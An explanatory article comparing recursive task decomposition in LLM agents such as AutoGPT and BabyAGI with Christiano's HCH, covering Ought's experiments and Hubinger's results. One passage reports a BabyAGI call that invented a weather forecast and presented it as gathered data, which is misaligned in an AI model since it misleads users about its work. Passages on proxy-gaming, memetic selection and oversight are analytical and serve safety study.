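# Recursive task decomposition in language-model agents, compared with HCH

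## HCH and the parts of an agent scaffold

Recursive task decomposition solves a problem by splitting it into smaller problems, splitting those again if they are still too hard, and combining the answers at each level. In many AI agents, a program asks a language model to break up a job, sends each part to another run of the model, and has the model merge the results. AutoGPT popularized a simple version in 2023, and the agent teams of 2026 developed from it.

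In January 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised form of the same structure, with people in place of models, in a short post later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as a precise stand-in for "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with unlimited time and help. Other researchers have since worked out what such a tree of people could compute and debated whether to trust it. How much of their reasoning applies to real agents depends on how closely those agents resemble HCH. The question matters in practice, since Christiano argued in 2023 that agents built from readable steps may be safer.

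### Hugh and the machine

The definition starts from a person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. Whatever the question, the machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give with the machine to consult. So the imitated Hugh has a machine too, which imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on down. Write H(Q, M) for the answer that a human H gives to question Q with the help of an assistant M. Then

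HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

Nothing in this line makes the process stop. If Hugh's habit is to pass every question on unchanged, each copy does the same and no one ever does any work. One reader of the post raised this, and another, Vaniver, replied that the outcome depends on Hugh's policy. A sensible Hugh answers whatever he can answer and breaks everything else into easier questions. Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture, and with some outcomes filled in the tree looks like this:

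- Hugh reads the conjecture and thinks: I could prove this if I had lemmas A, B and C.
  - A copy of Hugh reads A and thinks: I could prove this if I had Aa, Ab and Ac.
    - A copy reads Aa and proves it.
    - A copy reads Ab and finds a counterexample.
    - A copy reads Ac and reports no progress.
  - A copy reads B, and splits it or proves it.
  - A copy reads C, and splits it or proves it.

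The copy working on A now has a proof, a disproof and an inconclusive answer. It uses these to either write a conclusion or ask a new question. Copies exchange messages only with their parent and children in the tree, so copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

If the chain of subquestions never ends, the equation that defines HCH has more than one solution, and some of them are bad. A commenter called cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that in this case the choice of human does not determine what HCH is, and that someone has to rule out the bad solutions.

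A budget removes the problem. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to a human worker, each of whom has fifteen minutes. The worker may put sub-questions to further workers, giving each a share of the remaining budget. Ought also ran such trees with real people. HCH is the limiting case of f(x, n) in which n has no bound.

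The finite tree that cousin_it proposed has ten levels and gives each person one day to think and ten questions to ask. That comes to about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could get from no calculus to general relativity, or near it, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reply was that a day is too short for anyone to become fluent in calculus. If Christiano's guess is right, the tree as a whole could work out a subject that no person in it has time to learn. Researchers use the term factored cognition for solving a problem through small pieces of work, each done by someone who sees only a little of the whole. Whether this works for hard problems is the main open question about HCH's ability.

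### Weak and strong HCH

The 2016 definition, which researchers now call weak HCH, allows one question and one answer per copy. Each message has to be short enough for a person to read in the time available. Ought points out that weak HCH cannot even sort a list of a million items, because the list is too long to give to the first worker.

Strong HCH, which Christiano introduced in a later post, allows messages to contain pointers, which are labels that stand for data or for other agents. A worker can open a pointer to data or pass it on unopened, so a question about a whole book can fit on one line. In Ought's notation, a worker who sends a message to agent @1 gets back a reply and a new pointer, @2, which stands for that agent after the exchange. A follow-up sent to @2 reaches an agent that remembers the conversation, while @1 still refers to the agent as it was before. Workers can also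 send these pointers to one another, so a copy in one branch can consult an agent that another copy created.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared weak and strong HCH by the classes of problems they can solve. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) treats the human as a computer that can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In weak HCH, questions and answers are finite strings of ordinary text, and the human can read and write only a polynomial length of it. In strong HCH, questions and answers may also contain pointers to text of any length. The paper shows that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Hubinger's follow-up that July, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020),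 extends this result to every problem solvable in exponential time. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that any computer can settle.

The proof for weak HCH decomposes an exponentially long computation into questions about individual steps. The computation may fill more memory than anyone could write down, so each copy receives a question such as "which symbol stood at position *j* after step *i*?" rather than the memory itself. It answers by asking a few questions about step *i* − 1. Even very large values of *i* and *j* are short to write, so every message stays readable. In longer computations, the step numbers themselves become too long to write out, and copies need pointers to refer to them.

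These results concern an imaginary human. One commenter on Hubinger's first post objected that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, whereas people have fixed limits. The commenter noted that a person can solve a small instance of a theoretically hard problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is theoretically easy. That seems right, so the proofs are evidence about message formats more than about Hugh.

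Strong HCH, unlike weak HCH, lets Hugh return to the same assistant as often as he likes. He may therefore stop splitting the problem and keep asking one assistant to continue, which would reduce the tree to one person supervising one assistant with a growing memory.

### Iterated amplification

Nobody can assemble a billion copies of Hugh. HCH matters to machine learning because it describes where a certain training method would end up if it worked perfectly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called the method iterated amplification. It needs a human H and a model X, which at first answers at random. The composite system Amplify^H(X) consists of H together with several copies of X, and training repeats one cycle:

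1. H receives a question and thinks of a useful sub-question.
2. X answers it. H asks further sub-questions, up to a fixed number.
3. H writes an answer to the original question in the light of the sub-answers.
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives the same answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

At the start, X is useless and H does everything. Soon X can copy the simple answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. If X ever matched the amplified system exactly, it would satisfy X = Amplify^H(X), which is the equation for HCH with X in its place. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that an exact match would take an infinitely large model, infinite data and infinite training time.

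Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy problems. In one, the task was to find where an item lands after a shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. H can split this by asking where the item lands after half the steps, then asking the same about the result. Training was almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, and it used tens of thousands of example decompositions instead of tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of the human in all five problems, so they wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

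Iterated amplification uses the tree only to produce training data, one level at a time. The finished model answers in a single step, without the tree, and may have learned a method nothing like the human's decomposition. An agent, by contrast, runs the tree afresh for each task. It therefore resembles Amplify^H(X), applied several levels deep with a model in place of H, more than it resembles the trained X.

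Proponents hoped that this limit would be both capable and faithful to human judgement. On capability, Hubinger argues that the tree can do what the human cannot if the human can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. The tree would fail on any tasks that depend on flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. Christiano and colleagues require only that the sub-answers at each step help at all, even if the split is wasteful. Their worked example compares two designs for a city's transit system by asking separately about usefulness, cost and risks. It then splits cost into construction, maintenance, disruption and how to weigh money now against money later.

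That last item is a value judgement, and the hope of faithfulness comes from having a human make it in the tree. Ordinary training would reward a model for some measurable substitute, such as passengers' reported satisfaction, and a strong enough model might learn to raise the measure by manipulating the passengers. Checking a powerful system's proposals one by one is also difficult, as Christiano explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. If an AI system proposes a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no one can follow, people must either approve it without understanding it or give up whatever lies behind such proposals. In HCH, a human takes every step for reasons a human could follow. Hubinger states the hope in terms of control, since the limit contains only humans and people can decide what those humans do.

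Christiano was less sure than this account suggests. In his 2016 text, he acknowledged that a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable, and he left open whether a prudent human could make it both safe and capable.

### Calls, tools and scaffolds

A *model call* is one run of a language model. It takes in text and returns text, and the model itself keeps nothing for the next call. The *context window* is the text a model can read during one call, and it has a maximum length. A *tool* is anything outside the model that a call can use by writing a request, such as a web search, a calculator or a command on a computer. The *scaffold* is the ordinary program that builds the text for each call, runs the tools and decides which call comes next. The model, tools and scaffold together make an *agent*, a system that works towards a goal step by step. A *call tree* records which calls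 started which others. Each call is a node, and depth is the number of levels below the first call. A *handoff* is the message by which one call passes a task or a result to another.

In these terms, HCH is a call tree with Hugh at every node. Christiano also defined a version for real predictors, HCH^P, which is the prediction by a program P of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. A scaffold in which a language model calls itself comes fairly close to that description, as long as the model answers as a thoughtful person would. Today's models fit it loosely, because developers train them to imitate human text and then to succeed at tasks.

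### Three hundred annual reports

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of 300 companies' annual reports disclose a lawsuit over AI, and what each lawsuit cost. At 200 pages a report, that makes 60,000 pages, too many for one reader or for the context window of an ordinary model call. Christiano and colleagues had this sort of task in mind when they let H look at small parts of a long document as needed, and split a question into pieces that each depend on less and less of the text. HCH might divide the work as follows:

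- Hugh receives the question, with pointers to all 300 reports.
  - Ten copies take 30 reports each.
    - Three hundred copies take one report each and answer for that company.
      - Three thousand copies read 20 pages each and list every lawsuit they find, with any sums of money.

That makes 3,311 people, counting the first. The copy in charge of a report merges ten lists and decides which lawsuits concern AI. It will often have to ask follow-up questions, because page 31 may record a $4 million settlement of "the matter described above" when the description is on page 12, in another reader's bundle. In strong HCH the copy can ask both readers again or give a new reader a pointer to the whole report, but in weak HCH it has only what the readers wrote down.

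### Errors, lost information and human checks

An agent can differ from this tree in how errors accumulate, what information is lost between calls, and where a human can check the work. HCH makes an assumption about each of these that has to be justified for a real system.

HCH assumes reliable nodes. If a reader overlooks a footnote on page 143, a company is missing from the final answer, and nobody higher up has a reason to check. Ought notes that a mistake at the top ruins the whole result, that a mistake lower down spreads unless the people who use the result are careful, and that more calls mean more chances of failure, so a working system must amplify reliability as well as ability. Even in the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each added level. Making every node the same person does not help, since a mistake Hugh is prone to will recur throughout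 the tree. Some errors are also more likely than others to reach the top. A copy deep in the tree might drop its task and send up an urgent, gripping and false message for whoever asked the first question. In a large tree many such messages arise, and the ones that reach the top are those that people find hardest not to pass on. Hubinger calls this memetic selection and counts it among the forces that a safe HCH must keep out.

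It also assumes that narrow messages are enough. If the question doesn't say whether a dispute over automated hiring software counts as a lawsuit over AI, or whether "cost" includes legal fees, each of the 300 copies in charge of a report decides alone. HCH has an advantage over human organisations here, because every reader is Hugh and will tend to understand the words as Hugh meant them. But the copies don't know what Hugh learned after the work began.

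HCH puts a human, or a faithful imitation of one, at every node, so human judgement governs each split and merge, but no one sees the whole tree. Ought worried that every worker might act sensibly on what she sees while the whole goes wrong. It proposed a command that turns the entire tree into data for other workers to inspect, but warned that this inspection might be as hard as the original problem. Iterated amplification already reduces human involvement, since Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict H's decisions and use it to produce most of the training data. In an agent scaffold, models usually do all the splitting and merging. A person checks the work only where the designer has included a *checkpoint*, a point at which work stops, or someone can stop it, so that a human can inspect, approve or correct it.

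## People, then language models, as nodes in the tree (2018–2022)

Nobody can build HCH out of people, but a research group can run a small piece of it. Ought did this with volunteers in 2018 and 2019 to test whether people who each see only a little of a problem can solve it together. Language models then replaced the volunteers, first in a few experiments and by 2022 in working software.

### Relay programming and reading tests

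In the autumn of 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran Relay for Ought. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes and then left, and a newcomer took over the code and a shared document of notes. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a whole problem.

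Ought counted 98 sign-ups, 281 turns and about 47 hours of work on 40 problems. The players solved four, but they spent only about 70 minutes on each problem on average. Many chains stopped early, and 15 of the problems got fewer than five turns.

In the longer chains, some players opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading them. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug in its program remained until the last player, because ten-minute turns were too short to find it. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought listed several habits that seemed to help, including spending part of a turn preparing the next player's and writing tests for the parts already done.

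Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had predicted much of this before anyone played. He expected one of the harder problems to take more than fifty times as long by relay as it would take him alone. He wrote that explaining things is difficult, even between two copies of the same person when only one knows the answer. That worry applies directly to HCH. But he thought he would have been much more optimistic if each player had half an hour, even on somewhat harder problems.

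Ought's other experiment, Mosaic, kept the tree structure of HCH, whereas Relay was a chain. Each participant saw one question at a time, could answer it or ask sub-questions, and passed part of a time budget down with each sub-question. A scheduler made sure people finished the sub-questions before anyone returned to the question above. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and allowed 90 seconds per visit to a question.

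A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few questions. The time limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters, instead of limiting their time. It called both experiments exploratory and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

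### Arguments about film reviews

During 2019 Ought changed the task. Participants no longer had to produce an answer in pieces. They checked an expert's argument in pieces, which asks less of each person. The results appeared as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Ought (2020). The procedure went as follows:

1. An expert read a whole film review from Roger Ebert's collection and wrote a claim about it, choosing one that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false.
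2. True or false, the expert then argued for the claim, supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations.
3. A second expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely the claim in it was, given the evidence on the screen.
5. The original claim counted as true only if every step passed.

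The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. Each claim came in three versions: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and the full argument with subclaims, which averaged about four steps. At least four judges rated every step.

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones, and their median estimate was 50% for both. They did better when they also saw the arguments. Ought looked for the rule for combining judgements that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With the full arguments, the best rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. The version with quotations alone reached 65%, and the data are not sufficient to show that the extra level made any difference.

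Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules after seeing the data. Other reasonable rules brought the accuracy of the full arguments down to 55%. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step, even in arguments of only one to five steps. The best rule took almost the lowest estimate at each step and required it to exceed 23%, so one sceptical judge could cause a whole argument to be rejected.

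Some mistakes came from the difficulty of rebutting a claim with short quotations, not from careless judges. One expert argued for the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would have noticed, since one of the group is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters. In eight of the nine false claims that got past the judges under one of the rules, the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to show by quoting.

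These trees were so small, and the people in them so rushed, that their failures are weak evidence of what a full-size HCH could do. Christiano's guess about general relativity assumed that each person had a day and the tree had ten levels. Some Relay players could not have solved their problem alone, so nobody can tell whether splitting it caused the failure. Strangers also needed several turns to learn to work for the next player's benefit, whereas copies of Hugh could agree on a procedure in advance. The case for HCH depends on deeper trees doing better. Ought hoped that a tree of depth five would reliably beat one of depth two, but it never got far enough to test this.

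The kinds of failure are better evidence than the scores. Even patient workers would have trouble with a hidden bug, notes that take too long to read or a quotation that misleads out of context, as long as each of them saw only a small part of the task. Ought's sample may even have been an easy one, because its employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that a two-level argument could support well.

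### GPT-3 and arithmetic

By 2019 Ought had also put a language model in the tree. Its system used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to split questions such as "Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last?" into parts, then looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It got about 30% of such questions right.

EleutherAI, an open research collective, tried the idea on GPT-3, the much larger model that followed. It chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it. One task defined a chain of functions, each of which used the one before it twice:

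f(x) = 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2)

g(x) = 5f(x + 2) + 2f(x − 1)

h(x) = g(x + 3) + 2g(x − 3)

To find h(1), one call to GPT-3 lists the values it needs, further calls work those out in the same way, and a last call combines them:

- h(1) needs g(4) and g(−2), and comes to 316 + 2 × (−20) = 276.
  - g(4) needs f(6) and f(3), and comes to 5 × 52 + 2 × 28 = 316.
  - g(−2) needs f(0) and f(−3), and comes to 5 × 4 + 2 × (−20) = −20.

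This is a real call tree, in which a model does both the splitting and the merging. If the call for f(3) returns 27 instead of 28, g(4) becomes 314 and h(1) becomes 274, and nothing would lead another call to compute f(3) again.

EleutherAI also gave GPT-3 nested sums, such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)), and had it write out the working line by line within a single call. The accuracy of both methods, compared with asking for the answer at once, was:

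| Levels | Nested sums, with working | Nested sums, answer only | Functions, by call tree | Functions, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0% |

Splitting the work raised accuracy four- to elevenfold wherever the comparison is possible. GPT-3 was still unreliable, and at three levels the call tree almost always gave the wrong answer. On the nested sums, padding the direct questions with blanks to the same length made the answers slightly worse, so the gain there did not come merely from longer computation.

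In all of these tasks, the prompt showed GPT-3 exactly how to split the problem. EleutherAI then tried multiple-choice word problems, which require the solver to first work out which calculation to do. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked examples left out the step of turning the words into a calculation. HCH relies on Hugh's judgment to find the decomposition.

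### Summaries of summaries

The largest tree of these years summarised novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked at OpenAI on a team that Christiano helped to manage, and they described their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. The books averaged over 100,000 words. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. So an ordinary program cut each book into passages, and the model worked upwards:

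- One call writes the summary of the whole book.
  - A few calls each merge up to eight of the summaries below.
    - About 20 calls each merge 10 to 13 summaries of passages.
      - About 200 calls each summarise one passage of some 600 tokens.

Each call also received as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit, so a passage from the middle of the book came with some account of the story so far. HCH has no such link between neighbouring calls. The summaries helped, but they covered only earlier passages, so a call could not learn that a detail would matter later.

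People trained the model at every level of the tree by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. Dividing the work this way saved labour, because a labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than fifty times as long as one small task took. But labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. High in the tree, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a labeller could rightly approve a summary that faithfully combined false statements. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when its summaries seemed confused, but put this off because the models' context windows were too short and the labellers' task would have become harder.

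For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also received, but the model's average was far below the human average. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which they attributed to errors that build up from level to level.

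In one of their examples, someone in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Summaries also lost information that was spread across many passages. If resentment between two characters grows through fifty small remarks, no single remark is important enough to include in a passage's summary, so the final summary omits the resentment even if it is the book's main theme.

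A summary could also give too much space to a minor detail. One version of the model was trained on human examples but not the comparisons, and its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir had two of its few sentences about a woman named Laura who had advanced breast cancer. She was presumably important in one passage, but someone with the whole book in view would have either explained who she was or left her out.

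### Finding the call that failed

Wu and colleagues pointed out that a person with the whole tree can trace an isolated fact back to the original text. Ought made this kind of tracing its main line of work. By 2022 it was building Elicit, a research assistant for reading scientific papers. In September of that year, its *Factored Cognition Primer* taught programmers to write recursive question-answering programs around models like GPT-3. The same month, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a debugging tool that displays the call tree of such a program with the inputs and outputs of every call.

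*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used it. A developer writes a simple program, runs it on papers where the right answers are known, and opens the tree to see which call went wrong. The developer then rewrites that call or splits it further, and tries again.

One of their tasks was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing program picked the single most relevant paragraph and gave it to the model. This method answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 71% of trials. All 14 errors were on trials that did use a placebo, and each time the program had failed to pick the paper's clearest statement of this. In ten cases the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in four it contained some mention of one but the model failed to draw the conclusion. The new program asked about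 each paragraph separately and combined the answers, which raised accuracy to 98%. Accuracy in describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials. Accuracy also rose on two other tasks, from 53% to 70% on how many participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about natural language processing papers.

The developers had added a branch that identified a trial's groups and checked whether one received a placebo, much as a careful reader would, but the call tree showed that this branch contributed almost nothing. A few lines of code that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the yes-or-no question, though only 10% on the descriptions.

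Human judgement enters this process at a different point than in HCH. The developer designs the splits and inspects the calls beforehand, with the correct answers available. When a user later asks about a new paper, nobody inspects the calls, and there is no correct answer to compare against. Correct sub-answers also don't guarantee a correct final answer. Press and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments Reppert and colleagues review, found that a model still got about 40% of questions wrong when it had answered all of their sub-questions correctly.

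Reppert and colleagues expected that, without much better tools, training on final results would "eventually crush" methods that supervise each step. AutoGPT came out a few months after their paper, and from then on developers increasingly let the model choose the subtasks.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that Relay had failed for a reason that would also make HCH fail. In 2022 he wrote a post arguing that people can't split up intellectual problems in general. He called the post a rant and said it was harsher than his considered view. Most of his evidence came from ordinary business. An owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner with legal training to write a better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. He argued that companies would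 gain a lot from a general way to split up problems but have not found one.

Wentworth agreed that large companies accomplish things no individual could, and he counted assembly lines and competitive markets as proof that some problems split well. He doubted whether a group can succeed when nobody in it does a large share of the thinking. One commenter with experience of hardware projects described teams of ten who constantly explain things to each other, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm. The commenter thought such a project would collapse if the team were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

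Wentworth was also considering the use of such trees to work out how to make advanced AI safe, where a single sub-problem that people can't split could spoil the result. This part of his argument is weaker against ordinary agent scaffolds, because an agent that fails on some tasks can still be useful for the rest.

Wentworth also argued that a large tree selects for persuasive messages, a danger Hubinger calls memetic selection. This can happen even if no one means harm. He noted that people leave out awkward evidence by reflex, and that their reports will tend to get passed further up the tree. He thought copies of himself would watch for this, though he wasn't confident, and he suspected that most people overrate how well a society of their own copies would do.

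Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth too confident because HCH differs from a company in two ways. Its workers are all copies with the same goals, whereas real employees have different interests even when they mean to help. Its labour is also free, so it doesn't have to economise on coordinators as companies do. Dai had studied the economic theory of why firms exist. In that theory's models, nearly all the waste comes from people wanting different things, so most of it disappears when everyone has the same goals.

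Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature, that the main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Wentworth saw this as at least as much a problem of information as of incentives, the usual focus of economists, because people with identical goals would still lack the information. Prices, for example, let people in one part of an economy learn what a resource is worth elsewhere, which would be useful even if everyone wanted the same thing.

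Another commenter supported this with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations mostly stopped. Nobody had been cheating before, but the housemates hadn't known how bad a given outing was for the others.

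Dai accepted that prices carry information, but pointed out that working out such costs by hand only takes more labour, and HCH has unlimited labour. He also asked how anyone could know from human institutions that credit assignment would stay hard once people stopped distorting it for their own benefit. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

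Relay weakly supports Wentworth's view. Its players had no careers or departments to protect, and they still spent whole turns just reading other people's notes. But they were also strangers with little practice, and Shah argued that copies of a model have an advantage here. A company must teach its procedures to every new employee, while the designer of a tree of identical models can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it at every node. Wentworth accepted this but replied that if so much depended on it, researchers ought to be testing such procedures on people already.

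## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and planner–executor designs (2023–2024)

In EleutherAI's arithmetic tests and OpenAI's book summaries, people chose how to split the work before the model began. Two small open-source programs from the end of March 2023 left that choice to the model. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, shared a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent" on 28 March and soon cut it to a 140-line script named BabyAGI. AutoGPT followed on 30 March, according to Ivan Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* Its creator was Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the game and software company Significant Gravitas. In both programs, the user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly called a language model to decide what to do next and to do it.

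AutoGPT soon had more GitHub stars than the Python programming language, as Dan Chen noted in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2023), written for the venture capital firm Sequoia. But in *Auto-GPT*, Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, called the program an experiment that might perform badly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

### AutoGPT's loop

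Before the loop starts, one call to the model turns the user's request into a role and a short list of goals. When Maarten Grootendorst asked for a vegan chocolate recipe in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, GPT-4 created an agent called RecipeGPT. The role and goals go into the system prompt, the fixed instructions that open every later call. Lilian Weng's *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023) reproduces an early version of this prompt. In it, the model must make decisions without the user's help and may choose from 20 commands, which include searching the web, reading and writing files, running Python code and starting another agent. The prompt also includes a warning that the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately.

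In an early copy of AutoGPT's code, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The last line asks which command to use next.
2. The model replies in JSON, a text format that ordinary programs can read. The reply contains its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan in bullet points, some self-criticism, a sentence for the user and exactly one command.
3. The program picks out the command and waits for the user to approve it, unless the user has switched on continuous mode.
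4. The program runs the command and collects the result or the error message.
5. The result goes into the history of messages. The program also saves the reply, the result and any feedback from the user in a searchable long-term memory.
6. The loop starts again, until the model issues the "task complete" command or the user stops it.

Only the command in the model's reply triggers an action. The program displays the plan but does not assign its steps to anyone or track their completion. On the next call, the model writes a new plan, which may differ from the last. Users therefore saw goals with lists of steps under them, although the calls simply ran one after another. AutoGPT's early loop has no separate agents for creating and ordering tasks. Belcic describes AutoGPT as having such agents, but that description fits BabyAGI better.

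AutoGPT's command for starting another agent came closest to a real tree. It sends a single prompt to a model and returns the reply as text. This subagent has no tools and no loop, so it can't look anything up or start an agent of its own, and the tree never goes more than one level below the main loop. The main loop can use the subagent's number to send it further messages, which are added to their earlier conversation. This is a little like a pointer in strong HCH, except that AutoGPT keeps only the subagent's latest state.

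Each call in the main loop sees only part of what has happened so far. AutoGPT's code starts the prompt with the system prompt, the date and up to ten entries from long-term memory, namely those that most resemble the last nine messages. It drops memories until all this fits into 2,500 tokens. Then it adds messages from the history, newest first, and stops at the first one that is too long for the remaining space. It also reserves 1,000 tokens for the model's reply. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, roughly what GPT-3.5 could handle at the time, the space for recent history can shrink to

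4,000 − 1,000 − 2,500 = 500 tokens

That is a few short paragraphs, which must also include the question at the end of the prompt. The program stops at the first message that doesn't fit, so one long result also excludes all older messages, including short ones that would have fit.

### The annual reports in AutoGPT

Suppose the analyst gives AutoGPT the question about the 300 annual reports. The run might begin like this:

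- Call 1 plans to find each report, read it, note any lawsuit over AI and list the costs. Its command is a web search for the first company's report.
- Call 2 opens the report and asks about lawsuits over AI. The result mentions a $4 million settlement on page 31 but not what the dispute was about.
- Call 3 opens the report again, looks for the dispute and finds on page 12 that it concerned hiring software.
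- Call 4 adds the company and the sum to a file.
- Call 5 searches for the second company's report.

Call 3 can go back to the document with a better question because the call that identified the gap and the call that fills it share recent history. This is hard to do in weak HCH.

Later in the run, the agent can lose track of which companies it has finished. At four calls per company, it needs 1,200 calls in a row, whereas the HCH version linked the analyst's question to any page of a report through at most four people in total. By the fortieth company, the messages about the first thirty or so have probably dropped out of the prompt. The memory search doesn't help much, because it retrieves entries similar to the latest messages, and hundreds of entries about annual reports are similar to one another. No entry lists the companies still to do. The file shows which companies are finished,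 but this helps only if the prompt mentions the file and the model outputs a command to read it. Otherwise the agent may well look up company 12 again.

In HCH, one copy of Hugh works only on the report for company 12. The copy above it waits for ten or thirty answers and can see which are missing, so nobody has to remember that company 12 is done.

### BabyAGI's queue

BabyAGI keeps its list of tasks outside the model, in a queue from which the program always takes the first item. Each round makes three calls:

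1. The execution call receives the objective, the task at the front of the queue and the names of some earlier tasks. Its reply counts as the result, and the program stores it in a database.
2. The task-creation call receives the objective, the new result, the task that produced it and the names of the tasks still waiting. It writes a list of new tasks.
3. The prioritisation call receives the objective and the names of all waiting tasks. It writes them out in a new order, under instructions not to remove any.

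The database was supposed to let later calls use what earlier ones had found. But techy8855, a blogger who annotated the code, pointed out that the lookup returned only the names of earlier tasks, without their results. A call writing a final report would receive the name of the earlier data-gathering task, but not the data.

LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, kept this feature in its own version of the program. Its *BabyAGI User Guide* records a run whose objective was a weather report for San Francisco that day. The first execution call produced a four-step to-do list, ending with publishing the report. The other two calls turned this into a queue of five tasks. The next execution call reported gathering a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it had no access to weather data, so the numbers were invented. The queue then grew to nine tasks, including research into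 historical weather patterns. The third execution call, which had not seen the earlier forecast, gave a range of 60 to 70 degrees.

The run ended after three tasks, the limit LangChain had set. By then, publishing the report had moved from fifth to ninth in the queue, and the program returned no report. This version of BabyAGI could not have returned one, because it has no call that combines the results. LangChain's *BabyAGI* documentation attributes the lack of concrete results to the lack of tools. A search tool would have supplied a real forecast, but the call that wrote the report would still not have received it.

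### Chains, queues and trees

AutoGPT's calls form a *chain*. Each call has one successor, which receives whatever the program has kept of the record. BabyAGI's calls share a *queue*, so a result can lead to new tasks, but the program never returns it to a waiting call. In a *tree*, a call that generates a sub-question receives the answer and uses it in its own answer.

HCH depends on each answer returning to the copy of Hugh who asked for it. A copy who asks for a lemma knows why it matters and what to try if it is false. In BabyAGI, the task of gathering temperatures came from the to-do list, but once queued, it carried no record of its purpose. No parent call combined the results of the tasks, although the numbered list on the screen looked like a breakdown of the objective.

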